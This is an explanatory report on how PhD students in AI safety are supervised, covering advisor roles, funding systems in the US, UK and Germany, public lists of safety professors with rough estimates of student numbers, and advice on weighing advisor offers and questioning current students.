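# How PhD students working on AI safety are supervised

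## How doctoral supervision works and what a safety student needs from it

A PhD is a research degree that takes about three to six years. It ends with a thesis, a long piece of original work that a thesis committee of a few academics must approve. Each student works under an advisor (called a supervisor in Britain), the professor formally responsible for them. The advisor has more influence than almost anyone else on what the student researches, and often finds the money for the student's salary.

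Some people start a PhD to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, whatever their thesis topic turns out to be. These students need the same things from an advisor as other PhD students. They also need someone to tell them whether a piece of research would make AI safer. Few professors work on safety, so that person is often not the advisor.

### What AI safety research is

AI safety researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Many work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its developers intend, even once it is too capable for people to check everything it does. Others try to make systems hard to misuse, or work on technical AI governance, building tools that would let a government or an outside inspector check what a developer has made. Most of the work is experimental, with researchers training or probing a model and measuring how it behaves,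 but some is pure mathematics. Plenty of work that safety researchers need is not labelled as safety research, such as studies of what happens inside a neural network or why tiny changes to an input can fool it.

An advert from Oxford's centre for Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS) shows what a safety student might write a thesis on. AIMS is a doctoral training centre, a funded programme that admits PhD students in yearly cohorts on one theme. Its *Industry studentships* advertises a four-year place on technical AI governance and safety, starting in October 2027. The description contains at least three questions of about the right size for a thesis: how a developer could prove what computation went into training a model, so that an inspector needn't take the developer's word for it; how an outside auditor could examine an AI system without seeing private data; and at which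 points in building and releasing a system someone could usefully step in, and whether that would work. The advert puts all of this into one doctorate, which looks ambitious. Alignment topics can be just as specific. One applicant, commenting under the 2024 forum post *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, wanted to work on whether the reasoning that a model writes out is a true account of how it reached its answer.

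### What an advisor does

New PhD students are mostly used to taking courses and following directions. The advisor's job is to teach them to pick a problem and solve it on their own. Stanford Computer Science's *PhD Advising Guide* describes this as personalised teaching in how to choose research projects, carry them out, present the results and behave professionally. Most of this teaching happens in conversation. Weekly meetings are common, and the student typically describes progress and problems while the professor comments.

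According to Stanford, some advisors let students do whatever they want and help when asked, while others take the title "research assistant" literally and make most of the important decisions themselves. Most fall somewhere in between, and many give closer direction in the early years and then step back.

Advisors also provide funding and, in machine learning, compute, the processor time needed to train and run models, which few students could afford on their own. Stanford expects its faculty to make sure that their students have financial support for as long as they make reasonable progress. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* lists compute among the advantages a PhD student has over an independent researcher, along with an advisor, funding and a ready-made set of collaborators.

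Duke Computer Science's *Mentoring for CS Graduate Students* says that the advisor certifies that the student is ready to defend the thesis, suggests other faculty for the committee and chairs it at the defence. Advisors also write the reference letters that future employers read, and introduce students to people who might hire them or work with them. Adam Gleave, a safety researcher who enjoyed his PhD, points out in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that universities judge professors partly by how their students turn out, so an advisor has a selfish reason to want the student to publish good first-author work and land a top job.

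A professor who isn't interested in a student's topic can still pay the student, share the lab's processors, write an honest letter and approve a sound thesis, but will find it harder to give the work attention. According to Stanford's guide, professors are more likely to engage deeply when they have a strong personal interest in the research, and a student whose interests have moved away from the advisor's may need to change advisor or project to regain that engagement. So a safety student with an uninterested advisor can have a secure PhD and still get very little help with the research.

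### Who pays, and who picks the topic

A student's freedom to work on safety depends partly on the advisor's temperament and partly on the source of funding, which varies by country.

In the United States, the department usually admits the student, who may arrive without an advisor. Stanford's students spend each quarter of their first year working with a different professor, an arrangement called rotation. Professors can offer to take a student on at any point in the year, and the student doesn't have to choose until the end of the third rotation. Students have to approach professors themselves and ask whether they have places. They are advised to hold at least one firm offer before trying anything experimental, such as a quarter with a safety researcher whose group may be full. Not every American programme works like this, and in some fields a particular professor admits the student directly.

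PhD students in the US are paid mainly as research assistants, who do research for a professor, teaching assistants, who help run courses, or fellows, who hold their own grants. According to *Graduate Support*, from the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey of departments, American universities funded 99% of teaching assistants themselves, but only 40% of research assistants. Outside grants covered the rest.

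A professor who wins such a grant has promised the funder research on a certain subject, and the research assistant does much of it. Stanford mentions that faculty may need students' help to meet these obligations. *Advisor Selection*, a guide for civil engineering students, says that the head of the funded project is typically the student's advisor and that the project's research usually goes into the thesis. Computer science may be looser than civil engineering, but students there face the same pressure to work on the funded subject. If a student on a robotics grant wants to study deception in language models, the professor would need to find someone else to do the robotics work.

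Teaching assistants don't have this problem, but they have to spend hours teaching. The best position is to have an external fellowship, which is awarded to the student by a funder other than the advisor or the department. It also tends to pay better. In American computer science departments, the median fellowship for nine months of 2025–26 was $34,000, compared with about $27,400 for research assistants and $26,500 for teaching assistants.

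The United Kingdom has two main routes. On the first, the student applies to work with a named supervisor. At Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, applicants propose their own topic in a statement of up to 3,000 words, with concrete goals for the first year, and get a place only if a suitable supervisor is willing. They need the proposed supervisor's permission before they apply, so one professor can veto the topic before anyone else has read the application.

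Much of the money on this route is public. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funder, gives universities training grants, which they use to pay students. UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* sets the minimum stipend for 2026–27 at £21,805 and the fee level at £5,238. EPSRC (2021), the UKRI council for engineering and the physical sciences, describes doctoral students as free to explore new directions without pre-set deliverables. But UKRI tells supervisors to help students submit the thesis within the funded period, which gives a careful supervisor grounds to turn down a project that might take six years. Other places are funded by a professor's own research grant. For these, according to one commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, selection depends almost entirely on that professor's opinion.

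Doctoral training centres (CDTs) are the other British route, and they are closer to the American model. According to *Study Here*, from Oxford's AIMS CDT, first-year students take about 16 short courses and do two research projects of 10 to 12 weeks, while the director and co-director supervise everyone. Students choose a thesis project and a main supervisor at the start of the second year. Approved supervisors circulate a list of possible projects, students can also devise their own, and the centre's managers vet them all. For 2026 entry, the centre offered £31,000 a year to students eligible for home fees, in exchange for up to ten days a year of outreach and networking. Because the centre holds the money, students can consider different supervisors before choosing one.

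That doesn't apply to the centre's sponsored places. The governance and safety studentship has a title, an abstract and two named supervisors, Maike Osborne and Robert Trager, before anyone applies. This is probably the easiest arrangement for a student who wants that topic, because the supervisors have already agreed that it is worth four years, but it is a poor fit for a student who would rather study something else.

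In Germany the traditional doctorate is a job. According to Research in Germany, the student has to find a professor willing to supervise the thesis, and at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) most doctoral candidates are employees of a professor's chair or research group. TUM's *Doctorate as a Research Associate* warns that the supervisor "will be your boss as well". Posts range from half-time to full-time and are paid at grade E13 of a civil service scale. Teaching, supervising undergraduates and helping with administration take up much of the student's day, and TUM acknowledges that this may make the doctorate longer.

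The post normally fixes the general research area in advance. The student and supervisor then agree on the exact thesis topic during the employment, so the student can influence the topic, but only within the area the chair hired for. Germany also has Research Training Groups, funded programmes that mostly offer posts at 65% to 100% of a full E13 position, according to *For potential and enrolled doctoral researchers* by the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder.

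For a student who wants to work on safety, these differences mostly affect when to raise the subject. In an American department, they can raise it with three professors in turn during the first year and see who reacts well. At Cambridge, they have to raise it before applying. In Germany, the job advert has largely settled the topic, so it makes sense to look for a chair whose area already includes something close to safety.

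### Will it work, and would it matter?

Gleave thinks meetings with an advisor help students learn more quickly which research ideas are good. He is writing for people who want to become research leads, by which he means people who generate and filter research ideas and decide how to respond to the results. The only way to get good at this is to have ideas and find out which were any good, but testing one idea by experiment can easily take six months. An experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of how promising an idea is, so a student who brings one to each weekly meeting gets feedback on it right away.

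A student who tests two ideas a year will test ten over a five-year PhD. Discussing an idea a week with an advisor would cover about 250, although few students have that many worth discussing. The student also hears the reasons behind each verdict and can practise predicting them. Gleave recommends doing this with as many good researchers as possible, including postdocs and senior students, until the student starts to disagree with the advisor. He takes that disagreement as a sign of progress.

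Because the mentor's opinion stands in for the experiment, the student learns to predict the mentor and picks up any bad judgement the mentor has. Gleave more or less accepts this weakness when he says that where someone does a PhD matters enormously. He also allows that the gain is smaller in fields such as mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what a neural network computes), where experiments give quick answers.

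Gleave thinks that most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. He bases this on experience and offers no data. An advisor who meets students weekly, as many at Stanford do, will normally provide this much, but some advisors won't. One commenter on his essay, who did a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, replied that most advisors are too stressed to spend much time training students, and that developing and evaluating research programmes took up less than 1% of the working time.

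Another commenter complained that many PhDs teach bad methods and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave agreed with much of this and told applicants to ask an advisor's current students hard questions. But he thought an ordinary PhD teaches habits that safety research often lacks, such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating runs with different random starting points and reporting confidence intervals.

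All of this helps a student judge whether a project will work. Gleave is much less positive about how well PhDs prepare students to judge whether the result would matter for safety. He thinks they do very little to teach students to evaluate a theory of impact, which is an account of how a research result would make AI safer.

The first of the Oxford questions, for example, is about proving what computation went into training a model. A good cryptographer could probably tell within one meeting whether a proposed method would be too slow to use, or whether somebody had already shown that it can't work. The same person may have no idea whether any government would demand such proofs, or whether a developer with something to hide could train the model on other machines. Answering those questions requires a view of how AI companies and governments will behave in several years, and a professor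 can have an ordinary research career without forming one.

Experience alone doesn't teach professors to judge whether research is useful for safety. They learn what works when experiments fail and reviewers find mistakes, but they get no comparable feedback when a published result turns out to be useless for safety. Academic careers depend heavily on publications and mostly don't reward professors for asking. Gleave makes an exception for programmes where other students or professors care about alignment, because students there get practice arguing about impact. Even specialists disagree strongly about which approaches to safety will help, so a safety researcher's judgement of importance is much less reliable than a good engineer's judgement of feasibility.

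Gleave advises students to write up their best ideas as proposals of one or two pages, then ask safety researchers about the theory of change and AI researchers outside safety whether the project is tractable and technically interesting. An advisor who knows nothing about safety can judge tractability and technical interest very well, but the student has to find someone else to ask about the theory of change, and that person has no formal duty to reply.

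## How many professors supervise safety PhDs

Few professors do AI safety research themselves and take PhD students on it. A student with such an advisor can ask the same person whether a project will work and whether the result would matter. There is no official register of these professors. Two public lists name 103 people between them, but some of these people couldn't supervise a technical thesis, and some professors who do supervise safety students are on neither list. On rough assumptions, the professors on these lists take on about 50 new safety students a year, though the number could be as low as 20 or as high as 200.

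### The public lists

The longer list is the *AI Existential Safety Community* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and funds research on them. In November 2026 it had 64 faculty members, each listed with an employer and usually a title. Professors apply to join, and the institute invites applications from those "interested in free funding for grad students or postdocs". The list may therefore omit safety professors who already have plenty of grant money and include professors whose work is only loosely connected to safety.

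80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, publishes a table called *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. In November 2025 it listed 58 people by research area: 13 under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability, seven under techniques for improving human feedback, four under machine learning security, four under measuring and forecasting risks, two under multi-agent alignment, and 17 under "Other / across areas". It had no heading for governance, so a student interested in something like the Oxford question about outside auditors would have to go through the profiles one by one. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it chose the names, and some of these "potential" supervisors may never have agreed to supervise a safety thesis.

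The two lists name 103 people in total, counting the 19 who are on both only once. Of the 103, 72 work in the US or Canada and 13 in the UK. Oxford and Berkeley have five each. Neither list includes anyone at a university in China. Germany has two people, a lecturer at the Sonneberg Observatory and a research group leader at Helmholtz AI and TU Munich, so the lists are almost no use to someone looking for a professor who holds a chair in Germany.

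The numbers are small even in North America. The US and Canada had 4,220 tenure-track computing professors in 2024–25, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics. Fewer than one in fifty of them can be on either list.

Arkose's *Opportunities* (2025) is a collection of jobs and grants from a nonprofit that helps researchers move into safety. It links to a database of safety professionals, which users can filter by institution, role, and whether a professor has open positions. Open positions are the most important information on these lists for applicants, but they also go out of date fastest. Arkose last updated the collection in May 2025, and many professors who had open positions then will have filled them.

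### Checking the names

The Future of Life Institute seems to add people to its list and rarely remove them. An April 2024 copy of the list, which is alphabetical by first name, had 29 people up to and including Stuart Russell. By November 2026 the same part of the list had 55, including all 29 from the earlier copy. At least one of the 29 had probably retired, moved to a company or stopped taking students in those two and a half years.

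At least one of them seems to have closed his group. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post whose author tried to count everyone working on AI safety, organisation by organisation, lists Samuel Bowman's Alignment Research Group at New York University as having closed in 2024. He may well still hold his post, since the later copies of both faculty lists still had him at NYU.

The same analysis gives a rough test of the other 18 people on both lists, with separate entries for eight of them. Seven lead groups of four to 15 people, the largest being David Krueger's at Cambridge. The eighth, Roman Yampolskiy at Louisville, has a group of one, presumably himself. The other ten have no entry of their own, which doesn't prove much either way. One of them, Maike Osborne, is a named supervisor for the Oxford studentship, so is clearly open to taking a student.

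Some people on the lists work in other fields. The Future of Life Institute's list includes a visiting professor at the University of San Francisco's law school, a professor of ethics, law and AI at Pavia, and the observatory lecturer. The 80,000 Hours table includes Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, which is not a university. One person on the Future of Life Institute's list has the title "Associate Professor from 2025", so his entry was written before he took up the post and hasn't been updated since.

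Both faculty lists also omit Shi Feng at George Washington University and Yaodong Yang at Peking University, who lead groups included in the growth analysis. Yang's group has about ten people, making it one of the larger university groups in the analysis.

Neither list shows whether a professor is on leave at a company or has places for new PhD students. Applicants have to ask the professor or the professor's current students.

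### How many students they can take

The number of new safety students each year depends on how many professors are active and how many students each takes. The growth analysis includes 13 open groups, each belonging to one named professor. The groups have between one and 15 people, with a median of eight, and these counts probably include postdocs and research engineers. If five of the eight people in a typical group are PhD students and each stays for five years, the professor takes one new student a year.

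The low estimate is one new safety student for each of the 18 people other than Bowman who are on both lists. The high estimate is two new students for each of the 98 people left on either list after excluding Bowman, Clark, the observatory lecturer and the two people in law and ethics. The middle estimate assumes that half of those 98 are active and take one new student each.

| Estimate | Active professors | New safety students per professor per year | New students per year | Enrolled at once, on five-year PhDs |
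|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 1 | 18 | 90 |
| Middle | 49 | 1 | about 50 | about 250 |
| High | 98 | 2 | 196 | 980 |

The low figure is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out people like David Bau at Northeastern, who is listed only in the 80,000 Hours table but has an interpretability group of about 12. The high figure is hard to believe, because it requires every professor to have ten safety students, which is more than most of the groups in the growth analysis have in total. The middle figure rests on a guess about how many professors are active, which nobody has measured.

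*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the latest published estimate of the size of the whole field, put it in September 2025 at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety (two half-time people count as one) and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. Fifty new PhD students a year would be about 8% of the technical field. The same analysis estimates that technical safety grows by 21% a year, or roughly 125 people at its present size. Even if all 50 students finished and stayed in safety, they would account for less than half of that growth.

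### Are academics undercounted?

Some people think counts like these miss much of the safety research done in universities. In 2023 Leon Lang, a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, predicted in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* that academia's share of safety work would grow. He argued that most people who might want to do the research are already in universities, and that most new funders would pay for academic research because that's the normal thing to do. His evidence was weak, as he acknowledged. One member of the Amsterdam faculty wanted to design a course that included scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that can do things they can't easily check), and four others had begun to read about existential risk from AI with an open mind.

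More evidence has come out since then, and it mostly supports him. The Future of Life Institute's list nearly doubled between 2024 and 2026, although the offer of funding may explain some of the growth. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts generative AI papers from selected universities and companies between January 2020 and March 2025, crediting each institution by its share of the authors. Universities produced 438 of the papers on safety and reliability, or about 63%, and companies produced the other 255.

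In the growth analysis, by contrast, university groups make up only about a fifth of the people in technical safety. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because "safety and reliability" is a broader category than the one in the growth analysis and companies keep some of their research private. Still, it would be odd for a fifth of the researchers to write almost two thirds of the papers, and the most likely explanation is that the growth analysis misses many academics.

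This is likely because the author looks for organisations that work on safety, then guesses each one's size from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. A robotics professor with two students on safety topics wouldn't show up. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a catalogue of safety research, warns of the same problem in its own list, because academic work is "unindexed and hard to discover".

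One commenter on the growth analysis noticed that its estimates for past years had risen since the previous edition, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% higher than estimated. That would mean 900 to 1,200 people in technical safety. The author replied that part of the rise came from a change in method, because the new edition assumes that every organisation has always been its present size.

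The size of the professor shortage depends a lot on what counts as safety. One sceptic who replied to Lang said academics usually use the word for more immediate problems, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb or reducing the risk that a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Another expected universities to take up mechanistic interpretability and robustness, which means making models harder to fool, more readily than alignment itself. A third predicted that most academic safety work would do nothing to prevent extinction, but that 0.05% of it might be critical because academia is so big.

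Counting every professor who would supervise a thesis on robustness or interpretability would give a much larger number than 103. If only one in twenty of the 4,220 computing professors in North America were willing, there would be more than 200 there alone. The lists probably miss most of the people who could supervise a thesis that is useful for safety. Far fewer of those people could tell a student whether the thesis would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and the lists probably undercount this group by much less.

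### Why there are so few

A professor can supervise only a limited number of students well. Meeting eight students for an hour each per week takes a full working day, on top of reading drafts, teaching and applying for grants. Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week would halve the meeting time, but the student who has an idea a week would then have to wait for feedback on half of those ideas. There is little data on how much time safety professors give each student.

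Professors can also earn far more in industry. Gofman and Jin found that 221 AI professors left North American universities for industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives their later figures of 42 departures in 2018 and 33 in 2019, 28 of them by tenured professors. Forty departures a year would be about 1% of today's computing professors, but the rate among AI professors was higher because they are a fraction of that total.

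The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a larger study, which used US census records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The top 1% of earners in industry made at least about $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 in academia. Researchers left academia at a faster rate after 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. Those who left were mostly young, and many went to large, established companies. Losing a young professor reduces the supply of advisors more than losing one close to retirement, because the young professor could have supervised students for another thirty years.

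Academics' income from second jobs also rose after 2017. A professor who spends two days a week at a company would still appear on a faculty list with a full title but would have less time for students.

Most new AI PhDs also go to industry. The usual figures come from the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey, which covers the US and Canada. In 2010, 76 new AI PhDs went to industry and 72 to academia. In 2022, 280 went to industry and 79 to academia, and industry's share of those with jobs in industry, academia or government was 77%. Stanford HAI reports that this share fell to 65% in 2024, when 288 went to industry and 145 to academia. Nearly all the growth in those two years was in academia. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain, at least for new graduates.

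Safety PhD graduates could add to the supply of professors, but this will take a long time. If they choose jobs as other AI PhDs did in 2024, about a third of each year's 50 graduates would take academic jobs, many of them temporary research posts. A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031. Even if they become a professor immediately and take on a student that autumn, their student won't finish until 2036.

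Existing professors can take up safety much more quickly, because their departments have already hired them. A professor who becomes interested this year can advertise a safety project next year. Some of the Future of Life Institute's additions since 2024, such as Philip Torr at Oxford and Elad Hazan at Princeton, are full professors who presumably had long careers behind them when they joined. Professors like these also bring a working research group.

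### Where senior people are shortest

Outside the universities, the field has many beginners and too few people to teach them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring needs based on material collected in late April 2026, puts the number of people finishing safety fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. That is at least ten times the high estimate of new PhD students, though most fellowships are much shorter than a PhD and many of the fellows are quite junior.

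Many of these people will need a more senior researcher to guide them. The review draws on John Teichman's interviews with hiring managers. Teichman, who works at MATS, a large safety fellowship, found that organisations have so few experienced researchers that they mostly hire people who can already work without much supervision. Fellowships also often accept fewer people than they have room for. A student looking for an outside mentor is therefore competing with a couple of thousand other people for a small group of senior researchers, whom universities are also trying to recruit.

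Research managers, who help other researchers plan and finish their work, seem to be especially hard to find. The review argues that they needn't be great researchers themselves. A good one could take over part of an advisor's job, such as keeping a project on schedule, but would be less useful for judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

The shortage may get worse as AI systems take over more routine research work. The review predicts that the need for junior researchers will fall and the need for senior ones will rise, which would make it even more expensive for a university to keep a good safety professor.

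Much less is known about governance. The most detailed public account found for this report dates from 2023, and the newer data is unpublished. It indicates high demand for people who understand both the technology and the policy, the combination a student of technical AI governance would want in an advisor.

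## Choosing an advisor

Applicants who want to work on safety often have to choose between a professor who works on it and a stronger researcher or better mentor who doesn't. The public faculty lists include only about a hundred people in total, so few applicants will get an offer from someone who is the best in all three respects.

### Safety or a stronger group

In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave (2020) advised applicants to give the quality of a programme more weight than the chance to work on topics they considered important. He thought people who got no offer from a top group should probably spend another year or two gaining research experience and then reapply.

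One of his reasons was that students often change topic. Only top universities have professors across all of AI, so someone who goes to a weaker university for one good professor commits to that professor's area before knowing the field well. He also thought that students learn a lot from each other, that it's hard to keep up with a fashionable area just by reading published papers, and that universities still consider prestige when they hire professors.

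One argument for choosing a safety professor is that a PhD lasts long enough for the research itself to do some good, and the student can start safety research right away. Gleave answered that students are much more productive at the end of a PhD than at the start, so it may be better to concentrate on learning, but one commenter on his 2024 essay thought that a PhD outside AI safety wastes most of five years. Under *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, an applicant posted a list of twelve universities, and someone replied that they should think more about advisors with aligned interests than about universities.

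Much of this disagreement comes from different AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. A student who starts in autumn 2027 will finish between 2030 and 2033. If they expect AI to transform the world around then, their PhD research is most of what they can contribute in time, so the topic matters a lot. If they expect it in the 2040s, they can expect at least seven years after graduating to use what they learned, so good training matters more than the topic.

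However, Gleave argued in 2020 that if powerful AI comes soon, it will probably resemble today's systems, so expertise in current machine learning will be useful whatever the thesis is about. This argument applies much more to a student in a strong language model group than to one who spends five years on medical images. The trade-off is also milder than it was in 2020, because more professors at strong universities now work on safety.

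### Four questions and three offers

In his 2024 essay, Gleave suggests judging an offer by how good a researcher the advisor is, how good a mentor they are, how interested they are in AI safety, and how much flexibility the student would have to choose projects. He doesn't say how to weigh these factors.

Applicants can judge research quality from papers, but mentoring is harder to assess from outside, and many good researchers are bad at it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has no PhD, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because some have no time and others have never learned to be patient with students. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, from the same month, Nanda also warns that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have poor judgement about which ideas are promising.

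Suppose a student has three offers and wants to study whether the reasoning a language model writes out accurately describes how it reached its answer.

| | Safety professor | Famous professor | Statistician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good | Among the best in machine learning | Very good |
| Mentoring | An hour a week | Half an hour a month | An hour a week, with detailed comments on drafts |
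| Interest in safety | Works on it | None | Curious, has read a little |
| Freedom | Any topic within safety | Any topic | Needs someone for a medical imaging grant |

Gleave considers an hour of meetings every other week the minimum for most people. The famous professor offers about a quarter of that, so the freedom students get amounts to being left alone. The statistician is the best teacher of the three, but the imaging grant would take up most of the student's research time. That leaves the safety professor, who is the weakest researcher of the three but good enough.

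The comparison changes if the student wins an external fellowship, because the statistician would no longer need to pay them from the grant. The statistician would then be better than the safety professor on research and mentoring, and worse only on interest in safety. A student with long timelines who knows a safety researcher willing to comment on a proposal every few months should probably choose the statistician. A student with short timelines should probably still choose the safety professor.

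The famous professor's offer looks much better if a postdoc in the lab meets students every week and knows language models well. But postdocs usually leave after a few years, so the student may have to find a replacement halfway through the thesis. The safety professor's offer looks much worse if current students say that most meetings get cancelled, or that the professor hands out projects and expects students to do them.

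Very poor mentoring or very little freedom is enough to ruin an offer, however good the advisor is in other respects. Good research can more easily make up for a weak interest in safety, and vice versa. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a long post of advice by a PhD student, recommends developing a research agenda different from the supervisor's, so students need some freedom even with a professor who works on safety.

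Formal freedom isn't quite enough either. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, someone who quit a technical safety PhD in Germany says that a student probably won't pursue an idea the supervisor hates, even if it's a good one. The same person suggests checking whether an active community of safety researchers or AI companies is nearby, which Gleave's four questions don't cover. This could decide between two otherwise similar offers, because a student in an isolated place has fewer chances to hear that a problem doesn't matter.

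Sometimes no PhD offer is good enough to accept. Gleave thinks the best option on one career path usually beats a typical option on another, so an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

### What four PhD students advised in 2021

On 7 November 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, held a discussion with four PhD students: Stephen Casper at MIT, Rachel Freedman at Berkeley, Lewis Hammond at Oxford and Pablo Moreno at the Complutense University of Madrid. They mostly agreed with Gleave that an advisor's quality matters more than their topic.

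Moreno, whose university had nobody who knew about AI safety, said that a good supervisor makes a huge difference in avoiding burnout. He recommended looking for one who is open to new topics and lets students go to safety camps and conferences. He said that students who can't work on safety directly can at least pick a supervisor who teaches skills useful for it later, such as reinforcement learning.

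Casper thought applicants worried too much about finding an advisor who explicitly works on safety, because many professors who work on neural networks or AI policy do relevant research without calling it safety. If he had to choose, he would generally take a better advisor over a safety researcher and do safety work on the side, for example by writing a survey paper. Freedman advised aiming for a lab with good collaborators, a good advisor and relevant topics. She thought a top programme was worth a special effort only if all the labs the applicant wanted were in top programmes.

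Casper and Hammond both said applicants pay too little attention to the other people in the lab. Students spend much of their time with each other and with postdocs, and in a busy or high-profile professor's lab the postdocs may do most of the supervising. Hammond wished he had talked to the students and postdocs before choosing an advisor. A lab with two students who care about safety may be a better place to learn about it than one whose professor cares about safety but is never there.

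Two of the four, Casper and Freedman, had advisors who worked on safety, so they didn't face the trade-off they were advising on. Moreno, who did face it, chose quantum computing partly because it seemed the closest thing in physics to AI safety, but he later felt that it hadn't been very useful. Hammond, about halfway through his doctorate, found it much too short and said that British students can't easily extend. So a student who plans to learn first and move into safety later has less time to do it in Britain than in the US.

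The discussion took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, when the field was much smaller. Mentors are still very important in newer advice. Nanda says that how well a supervisor manages people is incredibly important, and when he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. But he and the former student in Germany are more willing to tell people to take a good research job instead of doing a PhD, or to leave a PhD partway through. Both have reasons to lean that way. Nanda, for example, hires researchers and once persuaded someone to drop out of a PhD to join his team.

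### Advisors who teach bad methods

The commenter on Gleave's 2024 essay who complained about bad methods and fraud also thought PhDs encourage writing that sounds clever instead of explaining things, and make researchers possessive about ideas. If someone's only offer is from an advisor who doesn't seem to do clear, honest, high-quality work, the commenter thought almost any other job would prepare them better for research.

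Gleave agreed that some labs put publishing above everything else and ignore fraud or results that nobody can reproduce, and he told applicants never to join such a lab. But he disagreed that almost any other job would be better than a PhD with a flawed advisor, partly because students learn to use baselines, confidence intervals and several seeds (random starting points) even without a great advisor.

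These habits can keep a student from overrating a result. Suppose a student builds a detector for lies told by a language model, and it is right 80% of the time. If the model was honest in 78% of the test cases, a detector that always answered "honest" would score 78%, so the student's detector barely improves on that. If the student retrains it with five different random seeds and gets scores from 72% to 82%, even the two-point gain may be luck.

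However, a student can do all of this and still mislead people by testing the detector on ten datasets and reporting only the two where it worked, or by describing the experiment so vaguely that nobody notices the problem. An advisor who mainly wants publications may encourage both. Gleave's point about baselines and seeds answers the complaint about sloppy work much better than the one about dishonest work.

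He also argued that the advisor is only one source of mentorship, along with classes, lab mates, other students in the year, postdocs and peer review, and that students have to learn whom to listen to. This is partly right, but lab mates have often learned their methods from the same advisor, and peer review is unreliable. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which found that an independent committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen as spotlights. Classes and researchers in other groups are more independent, though following them against the advisor's wishes puts a student in conflict with the person who writes their reference.

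Gleave said he had seen plenty of people with flawed advisors become fine researchers. He acknowledged this doesn't prove much, because universities may have admitted people who would have done well anyway. The commenter with the PhD in cognitive psychology thought academia was no worse than other fields for fraud and bad thinking, but had seen stressed advisors with poor mentoring skills do tremendous damage to students.

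Whether to accept a mediocre advisor also depends on the alternative job. Someone in the same discussion thread thought that five years as a research engineer was probably somewhat better training than most PhDs. That is plausible if the company has good researchers who take time to teach. An ordinary programming job wouldn't teach anyone to run a careful experiment, and Gleave is probably right that a PhD with a mediocre but honest advisor is better preparation for research. Gleave and his critic agree that a student whose advisor is dishonest should go elsewhere.

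### Asking current students

An advisor's students know the most about the advisor's mentoring. Nanda suggests talking to them somewhere they are likely to be candid, and asking how much time the advisor spends with them, what they get out of it and what they would change. He advises applicants to avoid an advisor whose students say bad things, even if the advisor has a great reputation. The former student in Germany suggests also talking to past students, who have less to lose by being honest, although many still need the advisor's reference.

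"Is your advisor supportive?" will mostly get a polite yes. It's more useful to ask about particular events:

- When did you last meet, and for how long?
- Who commented on your last draft, and how long did it take?
- When did the advisor last turn down one of your ideas, and why?
- Has anyone in the group written a thesis on something outside the advisor's grants?
- What happened the last time somebody couldn't reproduce a result?
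- How long do students take to graduate, and why did the last one leave early?

The question about graduating matters because Nanda has heard of supervisors who delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them. One student's complaint may only mean that the student and supervisor didn't get on, so it's worth asking two or three students.

New professors are harder to check because they may have no students yet, but an applicant could ask people the professor worked with as a postdoc or senior PhD student. New professors also often have more time for their students. In *Prospective students*, a new professor at Ohio State University promises to read every application that mentions him and expects to work closely with his students.

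In programmes where students pick an advisor after they arrive, applicants should ask about at least two or three professors, since the one they want may have no places.

### Describing safety interests to professors who may not share them

Some readers of an application may think AI could kill everyone, and others may think this is silly. Gleave's 2020 guide recommends writing two or three sentences on why the research matters to society, then moving on to technical topics. Digressions into moral philosophy and hints that the reader's field is less important are best left out.

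Gleave suggests writing the statement as if Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell will both read it, so that it appeals to each of them. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismisses most fears of AI escaping human control, while Russell has spent years warning about it. Gleave also suggests citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about accidents in machine learning systems, because it interests people well beyond the safety community.

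In American programmes, graduate students typically screen applications before professors see them, and most readers spend little time on each one. A colleague of Gleave's at Berkeley read 120 in one year and spent about eight minutes on each, although they ran to 20 or 30 pages. Gleave thinks publications and recommendation letters mostly decide admission, so a well-judged paragraph about safety will help only borderline applicants.

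Casper told applicants in 2021 to be as good at talking about self-driving cars or biased models as about human-level AI. In the replies to *Is interest in alignment worth mentioning for grad school applications?*, one person advised mentioning alignment only if the programme or the advisor works on it. Another suggested specific technical problems, such as interpretability, that can interest professors who don't share the student's motives. *How to apply for a PhD* warns against building a statement around an idea from outside mainstream machine learning and suggests writing different versions for different universities.

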